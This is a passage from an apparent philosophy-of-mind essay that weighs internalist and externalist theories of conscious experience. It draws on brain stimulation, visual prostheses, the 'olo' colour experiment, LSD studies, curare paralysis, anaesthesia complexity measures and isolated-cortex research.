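These results strengthen Pautz's case about colour. Brouwer and Heeger found that patterns of activity in the visual cortex match how colours look, but a match doesn't show that the activity produces the look. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, point out that stimulation can directly test what particular neurons contribute to perception, though few studies of the visual cortex use it. When current was applied to a site in Murphey's patient, the patient saw the colour that the site responded to most strongly.

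However, a tracking theorist expects the same result, because Dretske's account of hallucinations also covers those caused by an electrode. So the two cases count against the view that a person must be interacting with a coloured thing to see its colour, but not against Dretske's view.

### Letters traced on the brain

People who have lost their eyes or optic nerves can also see lights when a current reaches the visual cortex. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* reports that Brindley and Lewin implanted electrodes over the right side of a blind woman's visual cortex in 1968, and that stimulation made her see light in the left half of her visual field. In later work by Dobelle and colleagues, these lights, called phosphenes, appeared as soon as the current started and vanished when it stopped. A blind patient of Schmidt and colleagues saw some phosphenes in colour.

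Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, found that phosphenes didn't combine into pictures like pixels on a screen, as engineers had hoped. When they stimulated five electrodes at once in a sighted man, he saw two large blobs. The researchers compare this to pressing several probes into someone's palm in the shape of a Z, which feels shapeless, though anyone can recognise a Z traced with a single probe. So they traced letters across the surface of the brain by stimulating the electrodes one after another.

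The researchers could also divide current between two electrodes to produce a phosphene between the spots that each electrode produced alone. In one blind man, one electrode produced a spot about 13° to the right of centre and its neighbour produced one at about 5°. Equal currents through both produced a single spot at about 10°.

The participants were three sighted men with electrodes implanted for epilepsy and two blind people. One of the blind participants was a 35-year-old woman who had lost her sight at 27 and could barely detect light. The other was a 58-year-old man who had lost his at 46 and could not detect any. Both used a touchscreen to draw what they saw and also named the shapes.

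| Participant | What the participant had to tell apart | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted man | Four letter shapes | 15 of 23 | 25% |
| Blind woman | Five patterns | 14 of 15 | 20% |
| Blind man | Four letter shapes | 37 of 40 | 25% |
| Blind man, at 86 shapes a minute | A line going up or down | 26 of 30 | 50% |
| Blind man, at 30 shapes a minute | C, U and a backward C | 33 of 36 | 33% |

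The blind man had no doubt he was seeing letters, and in one trial he answered "N as in Nancy". In 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could identify some letters and the boundaries of objects using an array of 96 electrodes inserted into her visual cortex.

These findings bear on Pautz's puzzle about how an isolated brain could experience something round. The shapes that Beauchamp's participants saw matched the order of stimulation and the position of each electrode on the brain's map of the visual field. The map also determined which way round a shape was, since the blind woman saw a backward N and an upside-down V. Distances between points on the cortex can't explain this, because they would be the same for a shape and its mirror image, such as b and d. An internalist can appeal to the map's links with the rest of the brain, including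 the areas that guided her finger across the touchscreen. But she acquired those links while her eyes still worked, so an externalist can say that her past interactions with things to her left and right explain which way round the N was.

The stimulation was also much cruder than the pattern of activity a real letter produces. A printed T activates neurons that prefer vertical and horizontal lines, while a current activates every neuron near the electrode, whatever it prefers. Something similar happens with retinal implants. According to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*, most users describe a glow like that of a candle or a light bulb, usually white, blue or yellow. But by adjusting the current, researchers got nine people with a degenerative eye disease to see eight different colours. These results fit internalism, which predicts that unnatural activity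 will produce unnatural experiences. Nobody has yet tested the stronger claim that copying the full pattern would copy the full experience.

The electronics in these implants do only the work of the eye and the optic nerve, and living neurons still do everything after that. Even Searle, who rejects the view that the right computation is enough for experience, can regard the eye and the optic nerve as merely delivering signals, so the implants don't support that view. A current moves charged particles across a neuron's membrane, which makes the neuron fire and changes the signals that other neurons receive. The current therefore changes both what the brain is physically doing and what it is computing, so the experience could depend on either. To separate them, researchers would have to change the material and keep the computation the same, as the surgeons do when they replace Ruth's neurons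 with chips.

### A colour that nothing has

In 2025, five people in a laboratory saw a colour called "olo". The human retina has three kinds of cone cell for seeing colour, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. The M cones' range lies between the other two, which together cover all of it, so under ordinary light the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone.

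In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to produce that signal. They first classified 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small patch of each person's retina. Then they tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second at chosen cones. When they aimed only at M cones, people saw a small square of blue-green, more saturated than any they had seen before. On a scale from 1 to 4, people always rated its saturation 4, and rated the purest ordinary light of the same hue 2.9 on average.

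Three of the five were co-authors of the study, so it helps that Fong and colleagues didn't rely on descriptions alone. They let people adjust another coloured square until it matched olo. Nobody could get a match with the purest teal light available until they had diluted olo with white. In other words,

olo + some white = purest teal, so olo = purest teal − some white.

The purest teal is at the edge of the natural range, so olo lies beyond that range. As a control, Fong and colleagues sometimes shifted each dose of light so that it landed about two cones away from its target. The laser and the amount stayed the same, but people then saw the laser's ordinary colour.

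The laser didn't affect M cones alone even when the aim was good. Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that the cones caught went into the targeted cones, and the rest leaked into their neighbours. In one of the five people, M cones made up 32% of the cones. Suppose that the leaked light spread evenly and that the laser affected L and M cones about equally. Then, counting a full dose as 1, the average cone received

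M cone: 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.32) ≈ 0.55,
L cone: 2/3 × 0.32 ≈ 0.21.

So the M cones received only about two and a half times as much light as the L cones. A perfect laser, which would deliver light only to the M cones, should produce an even more extreme colour.

Olo is hard to reconcile with the claim that the felt character of colour is "in the world". By choosing which cones to stimulate, Fong and colleagues could make a single green laser look orange, yellow, green or blue-green, so the wavelength of the light doesn't determine how it looks. No surface could produce olo by reflecting ordinary light, so if seeing a colour consists in tracking a kind of reflectance, there is no reflectance for someone seeing olo to track.

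Dretske could compare olo to a fuel gauge whose needle somebody has pushed past "full". No tank is that full, but the needle's position still means something because the gauge's function covers the whole scale. This reply is reasonable, but since nothing in the outside world has the colour, only the way the visual system arranges its scale can explain why olo looks like a very strong teal and not a very strong orange. So olo supports internalism on the character question, but not decisively. The experiment also began with light entering an eye and ended with a signal to an ordinary brain, so it can't show what a brain would experience by itself.

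### Hearing an old tune again

Riccardo Manzotti defends a stronger externalism than Dretske's. He identifies Ruth's experience of the tomato with the tomato itself. Penfield's operations seem to be strong evidence against this theory, because his patient heard music when nobody was playing any. Manzotti replies, in a book with a chapter called *Neuroscientific evidence* (2017), that the current renewed her contact with music from her past. People can perceive things after a delay. When Ruth looks at a star, she sees it as it was years ago, because its light took years to arrive. The music might likewise reach the patient decades late, with her own brain as part of the route.

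The reply fits Penfield's findings better than one might expect, because most of his patients did recognise the scenes as their own past. But light from the star has travelled to Ruth, while all that remained of the music was a change in the patient's brain. An internalist can say that the music caused this change long ago and that the brain now needs only the change to produce the experience. The operations don't let us distinguish this explanation from renewed contact with the music.

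Olo is a better test, because nobody in the study had ever seen an object of that colour. Mixing coloured lights never produces a colour outside the range of the lights in the mixture, and olo is outside the range of all coloured lights. This counts against a reply Manzotti could make, that olo combines colours people had seen, as a dream of a golden mountain combines gold with a mountain. People might still be able to imagine teal and then exaggerate it, but that would be their minds altering past colours rather than contact with a past object.

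He might do better to say that the object is present. His chapter discusses supersaturated red and other "impossible" colours, and he describes afterimages as a way of filtering the world. If Ruth stares at a red patch and then looks at a white wall, she sees a greenish patch because her tired eyes respond less to the red part of the white light. The green she sees was already in the light. However, the laser light in Fong and colleagues' experiment is almost entirely of one wavelength, so there is nothing in it to filter out.

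Perhaps the object is the laser light *as it falls on M cones*. That distinguishes olo from the control condition, but the object that supposedly is the experience now includes which cells in the perceiver's eye the light hits. Manzotti can accept this, since an eye is a physical thing, but the theory then loses much of its appeal, which was that one could find the colour by looking at the thing and ignoring the person. His reply to Penfield remains a possible account of remembered music, but it doesn't extend to olo.

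### Feeling touch with the visual cortex

The experiments that externalists like best involve people who have never seen. A coil held against the head can send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull and activate the cortex underneath. In sighted people, a pulse over the visual cortex usually produces phosphenes, which are flashes of light seen without any light entering the eye.

In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006) applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind people before and after a week's training with a tongue display, which turns a camera's image into a pattern of small electrical tingles on the tongue. The participants had been blind from birth, according to a later review by the same group. Before training, the pulses gave them no phosphenes. After training, the pulses made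 them feel tingling on the tongue, and its position, strength and extent depended on where the coil was. Sighted people who had trained blindfolded and did equally well with the device felt nothing on the tongue.

*TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2007) reports a similar result without the device. Some early-blind people felt touches on their fingers when pulses reached their visual cortex, while blindfolded sighted people only saw phosphenes. The group's review, *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain* (Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues, 2011), reports that the person who felt touches when stimulated at the most places on the cortex was also the best Braille reader.

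Hurley and Noë introduced two terms for such cases in 2003. When a brain area starts to receive signals from a new source, it is dominant if its activity still produces the old kind of experience, and it defers if its activity produces the kind that goes with the new source. William James assumed dominance in 1890, when he wrote that if someone could swap the nerves from the eyes and the ears, we would hear the lightning and see the thunder. Some amputees seem to support his assumption, because they feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Part of the cortex that used to serve the hand now receives signals from the face, but its activity still produces sensations of the hand.

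The blind people's visual cortex seems to defer to its new input. Animal experiments suggest that the auditory cortex can do the same, as far as one can tell from behaviour. When researchers damaged the visual system of newborn hamsters so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles. The hamsters learned to tell visual patterns apart as well as normal ones did, and they lost this ability when researchers damaged the auditory cortex.

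Deference counts against a simple form of internalism, on which activity in the visual cortex feels visual just because of where it is. Externalists want to go further and say that what the nerves connect to, or what a person does with it, determines how the activity feels. Hurley and Noë favour the second answer, and the tongue experiment fits their view in some ways, because a week of practice with a camera changed how the same pulse felt.

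Yet the trained people felt tingling on the tongue rather than something across the room. They had learned through practice how the tingles changed as the camera moved, and O'Regan and Noë's rules for vision describe such changes. If those rules determined what the activity felt like, one might have expected the pulses to produce something more like sight. Perhaps a single pulse is too brief and shapeless for that, as one flick of a vibrator on the skin would be. Still, the result suggests that the tongue, rather than the camera, determines what the activity feels like.

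*Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* provides contrary evidence. After three months of training in which 18 blind people learned to recognise shapes by touch, seven of them reported seeing flashes of light that matched the touches. Scalp recordings showed activity in the visual cortex of those seven and none of the other eleven. Their visual cortex received signals that began on the skin, but its activity still felt visual, which is dominance. The difference may be that the seven had once been able to see, but without their histories this is a guess. Whatever the explanation, the tongue experiment does not show that a blind person's visual cortex always defers.

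### Did the brain change?

Internalists usually reply that training or blindness had altered the brain. Internalism implies nothing about whether two people with different brains would have the same experience, even if a coil stimulates the same spot in both.

The brains in these studies differed a great deal. Kupers and colleagues report in their review that the primary visual cortex of people blind from birth can be up to 25% smaller than in sighted people, while part of the nearby cortex is thicker. At rest, the visual areas used about 15% more glucose in 12 such people than in 13 sighted people. But a week seems too short for new long-distance nerve fibres to grow. Noë gives a similar reason for thinking that users of such devices had the same brains as before.

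Kupers and colleagues think the training unmasked connections that already existed. Even sighted people's visual cortex receives some signals about touch. A magnetic pulse there makes it harder for them to feel which way a grating runs, but doesn't make them feel anything on the skin, presumably because signals from the eyes overwhelm the weaker touch signals. In blind people, practice can strengthen those touch signals. So training may change the brain by strengthening its connections while leaving their layout much the same.

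The tingling might instead depend on activity in the areas that normally deal with touch. Neurons under the coil pass their activity on, so a pulse to the visual cortex might reach those areas along the strengthened connections. The visual cortex would then be triggering an old kind of experience rather than producing a new one. This would explain why the people felt tingling on their tongues and didn't perceive a room.

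The reply works, but it makes internalism harder to test. An internalist can explain any difference in experience by some difference in the brain, and a week of training will always produce one. Refuting internalism would require two people with the same brain activity but different experiences, and no study of this kind has come close to that. Functionalists can accept deference more easily than internalists who tie each experience to a particular piece of tissue, because functionalists think an area's job depends on its connections. But every case involved living cortex, so deference doesn't show that silicon could do the same job.

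It is also ironic to use the tongue experiment to support the environment's role, because the person, like Penfield's patient, experienced something that wasn't there. Nothing was touching the person's tongue when the pulse arrived, and the camera played no part in setting off the feeling.

### People who have never seen

The most informative stimulation experiment for the dispute about history would test whether someone blind from birth sees light when an implant delivers current directly to their visual cortex. No published case of this seems to exist as of December 2026.

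People have received such implants. *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (Koff, 2026) gives six-year results for the Orion, from a trial that six blind people joined in 2018 and 2019. The man who saw "N as in Nancy" had an Orion. Modern Retina's *Intracortical visual prosthesis* (2026) reports that surgeons in Chicago implanted a different device in a third blind patient in 2026. None of these reports identifies a recipient who was blind from birth, and the two blind people in Beauchamp and colleagues' study had lost their sight as adults.

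Elon Musk has promised that Blindsight, an implant from his company Neuralink, will give sight even to people who have never seen. He announced on 3 December 2026 that it would be available soon, but Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested it on humans. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* adds that the company has published results only from monkeys, which can't describe what they see.

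For now, the best evidence comes from the magnetic pulses, which produced no phosphenes in untrained people blind from birth. Someone who thinks that seeing light requires a visual past would predict this result, but so would an internalist, because a visual cortex that has never received signals from the eyes develops differently. The two explanations are hard to separate in anybody, since the past affects the brain that the researchers stimulate. In Ruth's case, the scanner would copy whatever effects her past had left on her brain, and the question would be whether those effects were enough without the past itself.

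An implant might still produce a sensation of light where the magnetic pulses failed, because it can stimulate a smaller area more precisely and over many months. If the recipient saw a flash on the first day, that would count against any theory on which people can have visual experiences only after interacting with visible things themselves. It would be compatible with Dretske's theory, on which the recipient's visual system could have inherited its functions from ancestors who could see. If the recipient felt a touch at first and began to see only after weeks of steering a camera, that would be much better evidence for O'Regan and Noë's theory than the tongue display has provided, and internalists would look for an explanation in changes to the recipient's brain.

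## Evidence from drugs and from brains cut off from the world

Nobody blind from birth seems to have received a visual implant, but some people blind from birth have taken LSD. The drug often gives sighted people vivid visual hallucinations, and it does not need light to act on the brain. If a human brain can produce visual experience regardless of its past, LSD might make a person blind from birth see colours for the first time.

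In 1963, Krill and colleagues gave a hallucinogen to 24 totally blind people, some of whom had once been able to see. Live Science's *What Do Blind People 'See' When They Take LSD?* describes the study as an ophthalmologist's test of the role of the retina, so it didn't cover participants' other experiences. *Synaesthetic hallucinations induced by psychedelic drugs in a congenitally blind man* (Dell'Erba, Brown and Proulx, 2018) reports that those blind from birth had no visual hallucinations. But one person who had gone blind later saw coloured lights when brushing their teeth or hearing a handclap.

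Dell'Erba and colleagues interviewed BP, a former rock musician who lost his sight after being born prematurely in 1948 and regularly took LSD in the 1970s. He told them, "I can't see or imagine what light or dark might look like". He never had visual images on the drug, but his hearing and touch changed a great deal. Music seemed to break apart and echo, and everything he touched felt velvety. Bach's third Brandenburg Concerto made him feel immersed in a waterfall. He called this almost tactile, but only because touch was the nearest comparison he had.

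An externalist can take these findings to mean that LSD reworks what a person's senses have already supplied. BP had heard and touched things, so the drug could alter his experience of sounds and textures, but he had never seen colours for it to alter. Internalists can instead say that his visual cortex developed differently, as it does in kittens deprived of sight, which is also how they explain why magnetic pulses produce no phosphenes in people like him. On this explanation, BP's past matters only because of how it affected his brain.

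Swamp-Ruth would be the ideal participant because she has a normal visual cortex and no past, but she would describe brilliant colours after taking LSD whether or not she experienced any, because Ruth would describe them. BP's case also doesn't support every externalist theory. On Dretske's theory, BP could have inherited the function of indicating red from his sighted ancestors, so Dretske, like an internalist, would have to explain the missing hallucinations by how BP's brain developed. The case fits better with theories that require contact with visible things during a person's own life.

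It is also unclear how BP would know that an experience was visual. If his waterfall had included a patch of blue, he couldn't have recognised it as blue. Someone blind from birth could also mistake a non-visual experience for a visual one. When Ring and Cooper interviewed 14 people blind from birth about near-death experiences, about two thirds reported what they took to be visual experiences, although they had never seen anything to compare them with. Dell'Erba and colleagues add that BP was recalling events from more than 40 years earlier, and that they couldn't independently confirm that he was blind from birth rather than from soon afterwards.

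### Music that suddenly matters

BP also said that LSD gave him deeper thoughts and more understanding of the music he was listening to. Preller, Herdener and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in *The fabric of meaning and subjective effects in LSD-induced states*. According to IBTimes UK, they tested 22 people on a placebo, on LSD, and on LSD after a dose of ketanserin. Ketanserin blocks some of the brain's serotonin receptors, the molecules on neurons that respond to the chemical messenger serotonin.

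The University of Zurich's *LSD alters perception via serotonin receptors* reports that, before the experiment, participants sorted 30 pieces of music into those that mattered to them personally and those that didn't. According to the Beckley Foundation's *Why taking LSD makes music more meaningful* (2017), each participant chose six short excerpts that meant something to them, and Preller matched these with similar-sounding excerpts that didn't. The matching makes it less likely that differences in sound explained the ratings.

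On LSD, participants found personal meaning in pieces of music they had called meaningless. Taking ketanserin first eliminated this effect and LSD's general effects on how they felt. Brain scans linked the change in meaning to regions along the midline of the cortex. Preller and colleagues conclude that the serotonin 2A receptor plays a crucial part in making things seem personally relevant. In a related study of 25 adults, Barrett, Preller and colleagues (2017) found that LSD alters the brain's response to changes in music through the same receptor (*Serotonin 2A Receptor Signaling Underlies LSD-induced Alteration of the Neural Response*).

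Later trials tested the blocker with other doses and timings. In *Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, taking ketanserin an hour before 200 micrograms of LSD made the dose feel about as strong as 25 micrograms. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, taking ketanserin after LSD shortened the LSD's effects from an average of 8.5 hours to 3.5.

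An internalist can point out that the music was the same in every condition, and that a change at one kind of receptor made the difference. This shows that a person's present surroundings alone don't determine their experience, but hardly any externalist thinks they do. O'Regan and Noë think experience depends on what the brain enables a person to do with the surroundings, and a tracking theorist can say that LSD makes the brain misrepresent the music as important to the listener.

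The word "meaning" has two senses here. The argument that experience needs surroundings is about reference, or what a state is about, while Preller and colleagues measured a feeling that something matters. If Ruth takes LSD and finds the tomato profoundly significant, her experience is still about the tomato, as it was before she took the drug. So the experiment doesn't show that a receptor gives brain states their reference, or that they could have reference without any surroundings.

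One of BP's stories describes the opposite case, in which words still referred to the same things but he temporarily lost his understanding of them. At a party in 1971, he could hear every word people said and knew that they were speaking English, but the words made no sense to him.

The result is more relevant to the view that an entity feels a state because it has something at stake. LSD made the music important to people, although it had no more bearing on their survival than before. A defender of that view can answer that the brain mechanisms that make things feel important evolved to keep animals alive, and that LSD activates them when survival isn't at stake. But then the feeling depends on those mechanisms being active, and a critic will ask why a copy of them couldn't have the feeling when nothing is at stake for the copy.

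### What a drug changes

People who think that experience depends on the brain's biology sometimes cite drugs as evidence, since a tiny amount of one chemical can transform what a person feels. A computational functionalist can accept this. To see why, suppose that a neuron fires whenever the signals it receives add up to at least a threshold:

total input ≥ threshold.

Suppose a neuron's threshold is 10 and its total input is 8, so it stays silent. If a drug binds to its receptors and lowers the threshold to 7, the same input makes it fire. By changing the cell's chemistry, the drug has changed the rule that takes the cell from one state to the next. Chalmers defines functional organisation in terms of such rules, so a drug that changes them changes the computation.

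Real drugs do more than this. *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia* describes how psilocin, which acts on the same type of receptor as LSD, excites certain large neurons deep in the cortex and inhibits some of the smaller cells around them. The engineers could change the corresponding rules in Ruth's simulation. The simulation would then report that a dull tune had become profound, and a simulated dose of ketanserin would stop the effect. A biological naturalist would expect the same reports, but would say that the simulation was describing a drug trip without having one.

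A drug that changed experience without changing any neuron's activity would be a problem for functionalists. But a person taking it couldn't report the change, because speech depends on neurons, and theirs would behave as they would have without the drug. In a trial, the drug would appear to have no effect. The drugs that researchers can study, including anaesthetics and LSD, are therefore those that alter both the brain's chemistry and its computation.

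### Awake and unable to move

Other drugs leave the brain's activity largely unchanged but take away movement, which action-based theories consider important. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* describes an experiment that Smith carried out on himself because he was uneasy about doctors paralysing patients without sedating them. On 10 January 1946, his colleagues gave him d-tubocurarine, a purified extract of the arrow poison curare. It stops nerves from moving muscles, including those used for breathing, so his colleagues stood ready to put a tube down his throat. They also recorded his EEG, the electrical activity picked up by electrodes on his scalp, to check that he was awake.

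Smith stayed conscious while completely unable to move, and he and his colleagues published a minute-by-minute account in 1947. A single clear case is enough to refute the claim that experience can't occur without movement, even though one man's memory would usually be weak evidence.

| What experience might require | Did Smith have it? |
|---|---|
| Moving at the time | No |
| Eyes and limbs that one can move | No |
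| Trying to move | Presumably |
| Knowing how sensations would change if one moved | Yes |
| A past in which one has moved | Yes |
| A living body that regulates itself | Yes, with help from his colleagues |

The experiment refutes the view that Ruth sees a plate only while she is exploring it. It also counts against the view that someone is ready to look only if they can move their eyes at that moment. That view would have been a reason to deny that Ruth's simulation sees anything without input. A defender could reply that Smith was able to move in a looser sense, since the drug would soon wear off. The experiment is compatible with the other requirements in the table. O'Regan and Noë can still say that seeing consists in using one's knowledge of how things would look from elsewhere. Smith's senses also kept working, so he was receiving signals from the world even though he couldn't act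 on it.

Illness can cause a more thorough disconnection. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), discuss locked-in syndrome, in which damage to the brainstem cuts nearly all the fibres that control movement. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down, which lets them hold conversations. Some lose even these movements, and their paralysis may be permanent, so the looser sense of being able to move doesn't apply to them. Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that these patients remain conscious, although they can't report it.

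In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, inflammation of the nerves can cause complete paralysis and block much of the input from the senses. Some patients become so unresponsive that doctors could mistake their condition for brain death, yet their brain scans look normal, and their EEGs, where recorded, show a waking pattern or only mild slowing. Many report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations in the early stages, before they lose the ability to communicate. Most who recover are confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while totally paralysed.

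These patients come closer than Smith did to Ruth's simulation with no input. Their experience seems to become stranger, but it doesn't stop. Their senses aren't completely blocked, though, so a determined externalist can say that the remaining input is enough to sustain experience.

### Dreams under ketamine

The anaesthetic ketamine cuts off the senses while leaving the nerves intact. Bayne and colleagues report that at some doses it blocks signals from both the outside world and inside the body, so surgeons can operate. Researchers call experience under these conditions disconnected consciousness, which *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* defines as dreams or dream-like experience that the external world isn't driving.

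Someone under an anaesthetic can't report an experience at the time, so researchers have looked for a sign of it in the brain. One candidate is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and use electrodes on the scalp to record how the activity spreads over the next few hundred milliseconds. They turn the response into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and write a 1 wherever the pulse reliably caused activity. Then they work out how far a computer can compress the grid. In outline,

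PCI = length of the compressed grid ÷ length expected for a random grid with as many ones.

The row 111111000000 can be described completely as "six ones, then six zeros", but the row 101100111010 has no such short description. The grid compresses well if the pulse affects only one spot, because nearly every entry is zero, or if the pulse sets off the same simple wave everywhere, because the rows are all alike. The index is high only when the pulse affects many places and they respond in different ways.

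In 2015, Sarasso and colleagues randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of three anaesthetics, propofol, xenon or ketamine, and measured each person's PCI awake and again under the drug, according to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, which reuses their data. All the volunteers became completely unresponsive. After the volunteers woke up, the researchers asked whether they had experienced anything. The results in the table come from the review *Dreaming during anaesthesia*.

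| Drug | People who reported dreams | Response to the pulse | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0 of 6 | Weak, and confined to the place where the pulse arrived | Low |
| Xenon | 0 of 6 | Strong and widespread, but the same slow wave everywhere | Low |
| Ketamine | 6 of 6 | Widespread and constantly changing, much as in a waking brain | High, similar to wakefulness |

Xenon is the most informative of the three. Under xenon, a pulse set off plenty of activity across the brain, but nobody described a dream afterwards, though one person had a vague impression from just before waking. So the amount of activity doesn't seem to determine whether someone has experiences. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* used another measure of complexity and also found a steep drop with propofol and a much smaller one with ketamine.

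The samples are very small, and the paper that reuses the data counts only five people per drug. A person who reports no dream may have had one and forgotten it. In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, some people reported dreams after becoming unresponsive on propofol, so the zero in the table doesn't show that propofol always abolishes experience. The ketamine result is less open to doubt, because it is hard to see why all six people would describe dreams if they had experienced nothing. Some might have dreamed only while waking up, but their high PCI during anaesthesia makes that less likely.

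Internalists can cite the ketamine dreams as evidence that experience doesn't need an exchange with the surroundings while it is happening. Ordinary dreams already suggested this, but a sleeper still hears an alarm clock, whereas someone on ketamine may not feel even a surgeon's knife. Externalists who think experience depends on past contact with the world can reply, as they do about ordinary dreams, that the volunteers were adults with a lifetime of such contact. Those who emphasise the living body can add that the volunteers' brains were still attached to bodies that needed looking after.

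To measure the PCI of Ruth's simulation, the engineers could simulate a magnetic pulse and calculate the simulated cortex's response. If the emulation is faithful, the score will be as high as Ruth's. But this test has the same weakness as asking the simulation whether it is conscious, since an emulation reproduces the brain's responses to a pulse as well as its speech. The engineers could instead send a real pulse into the computer, but that would probably crash it. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* notes that both integrated information theory and global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information that becomes available throughout the brain, lead people to expect complex activity in a conscious brain. The two theories still disagree about the simulation. A supporter of integrated information theory will want to know about the causes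 at work in the chips, while someone who cares only about which information is available to which process can accept the calculated response. The index has worked well on human brains, where the physical causes and the availability of information occur together.

### Half a brain with no connections

After ketamine wears off, people can describe what they dreamed. Bayne and colleagues ask whether there could also be experience in brain tissue that has no working connections with the world. They call this an island of awareness, meaning a stream of experience that isn't shaped by signals from the body or the outside world and can't be expressed through movement. One might be found in children who have had a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased part of the cortex and everything else, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood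 supply. The child can still describe their experiences because the rest of the brain stays connected, but nobody can question the disconnected part to find out whether it has experiences too.

Early brain scans gave mixed evidence. In two children, the disconnected half kept some of its usual patterns of coordinated activity, and a computer program classed it with the brains of minimally conscious patients. A larger study found all of the usual resting networks in the disconnected half, including one that is active when people daydream. But these networks can also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma.

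*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) looked at electrical activity instead, using EEGs from ten children aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child was awake for one recording before the operation and another 7 to 35 months after it.

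Their main measure describes how quickly the strength of the signal falls off from slow rhythms to fast ones. Over most of the range,

power at frequency f ≈ constant × f^β,

where β is a negative number called the spectral exponent. If β is −1, the power halves each time the frequency doubles. If β is −3, it falls to an eighth. A more negative β means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

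After the operation, β was more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 healthy children, recorded awake and asleep. The connected side of the brain resembled a waking brain, while the disconnected side resembled one in the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, in which people do sometimes dream. It had stayed that way for up to three years, even while the child was playing or watching cartoons. However, the slow waves were smaller and longer than in natural sleep, and the short bursts of faster activity called spindles were missing, as expected without the thalamus, the structure deep in the brain that produces them.

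Slow waves are evidence against experience because neurons repeatedly fall silent together during them, which interrupts the complex interactions that a high PCI reflects. Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that awareness in the disconnected cortex is reduced or absent. Their caution is justified. In a large survey, people reported no experience about 70% of the time in the deepest stage of sleep, but in many other cases they did report something. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while plainly conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region behaving differently, and activity in the diseased cortex was already somewhat slow before the operation.

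A piece of brain cut off from its surroundings goes to sleep, which at first sight is the best evidence yet that experience needs a world. The tissue had years of contact with the world before it was cut off, so if it feels nothing, past contact isn't enough by itself to give it experience.

But the surgeons also cut the links to the thalamus and to the parts of the brainstem that keep the cortex awake, not just those to the senses and muscles. As a partial check on which cut mattered, the children's other hemisphere lost its connections with the disconnected tissue but kept those with the thalamus and brainstem, and it showed no significant slowing. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of input from these deeper structures. Experiments on small pieces of isolated animal cortex suggest that cortex produces slow waves by default. Bayne and colleagues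 describe 10 by 6 mm pieces that produced only an occasional burst of activity, and 30 by 20 mm pieces that settled into a slow rhythm of about one wave a second.

Whether this helps the environmental view depends on what the deeper structures contribute. Bayne and colleagues compare two possibilities. If the contribution is merely causal, electrical or chemical stimulation might wake the disconnected cortex just as well, and it might then have experiences without an environment. If the contribution is constitutive, activity in the deeper structures is part of the experience. The cortex then couldn't be conscious by itself, but a whole brain still might be, even in complete isolation. In either case, what the disconnected cortex lacks doesn't have to be an object in the outside world.

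The set-up with no input is therefore quite different from a hemispherotomy. The engineers disconnect the simulated sensory and motor nerves but leave the simulated brainstem and thalamus in place, so a faithful simulation should keep producing waking or dreaming activity, as the patients with Guillain–Barré syndrome did. If the engineers had scanned only Ruth's cortex, the simulation would probably start producing slow waves within moments, and a computational functionalist would have as much reason as anyone else to doubt that it felt anything.

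### Brains without bodies, and brains without a past

A whole brain outside a body would be a closer match. Bayne and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vrselja and colleagues (2019), who took brains from pigs that had been dead for up to four hours and connected them to a machine that pumped in oxygen and nutrients. Many cells worked again for several hours, and some synapses became active without any stimulation. There was no sign of coordinated activity across the brain, but the fluid contained a substance that suppresses neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what the brains could have done without it. If a repeat without that substance found complex activity, the brain would be a serious candidate for an island of awareness. Thompson and Cosmelli might reply that the machine was performing some of a body's functions.

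Bayne and colleagues think that finding an island of awareness would challenge externalism. It would challenge the view that experience requires ongoing interaction with the world. But externalists who appeal to history could accept experience in a pig's brain or a child's hemisphere, because both interacted with the world in the past.

Researchers can test those externalists' views by growing something close to living brain tissue that has never had any contact with the world. Cerebral organoids are small three-dimensional structures grown from stem cells, and some produce waves of activity that share features with the EEGs of premature babies. They have no senses and have never had a body. If an organoid felt anything, that would be hard to reconcile with any theory that requires a creature to have interacted with the world itself before it can have experiences. Dretske could perhaps still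 appeal to the evolutionary history of the organoid's genes.

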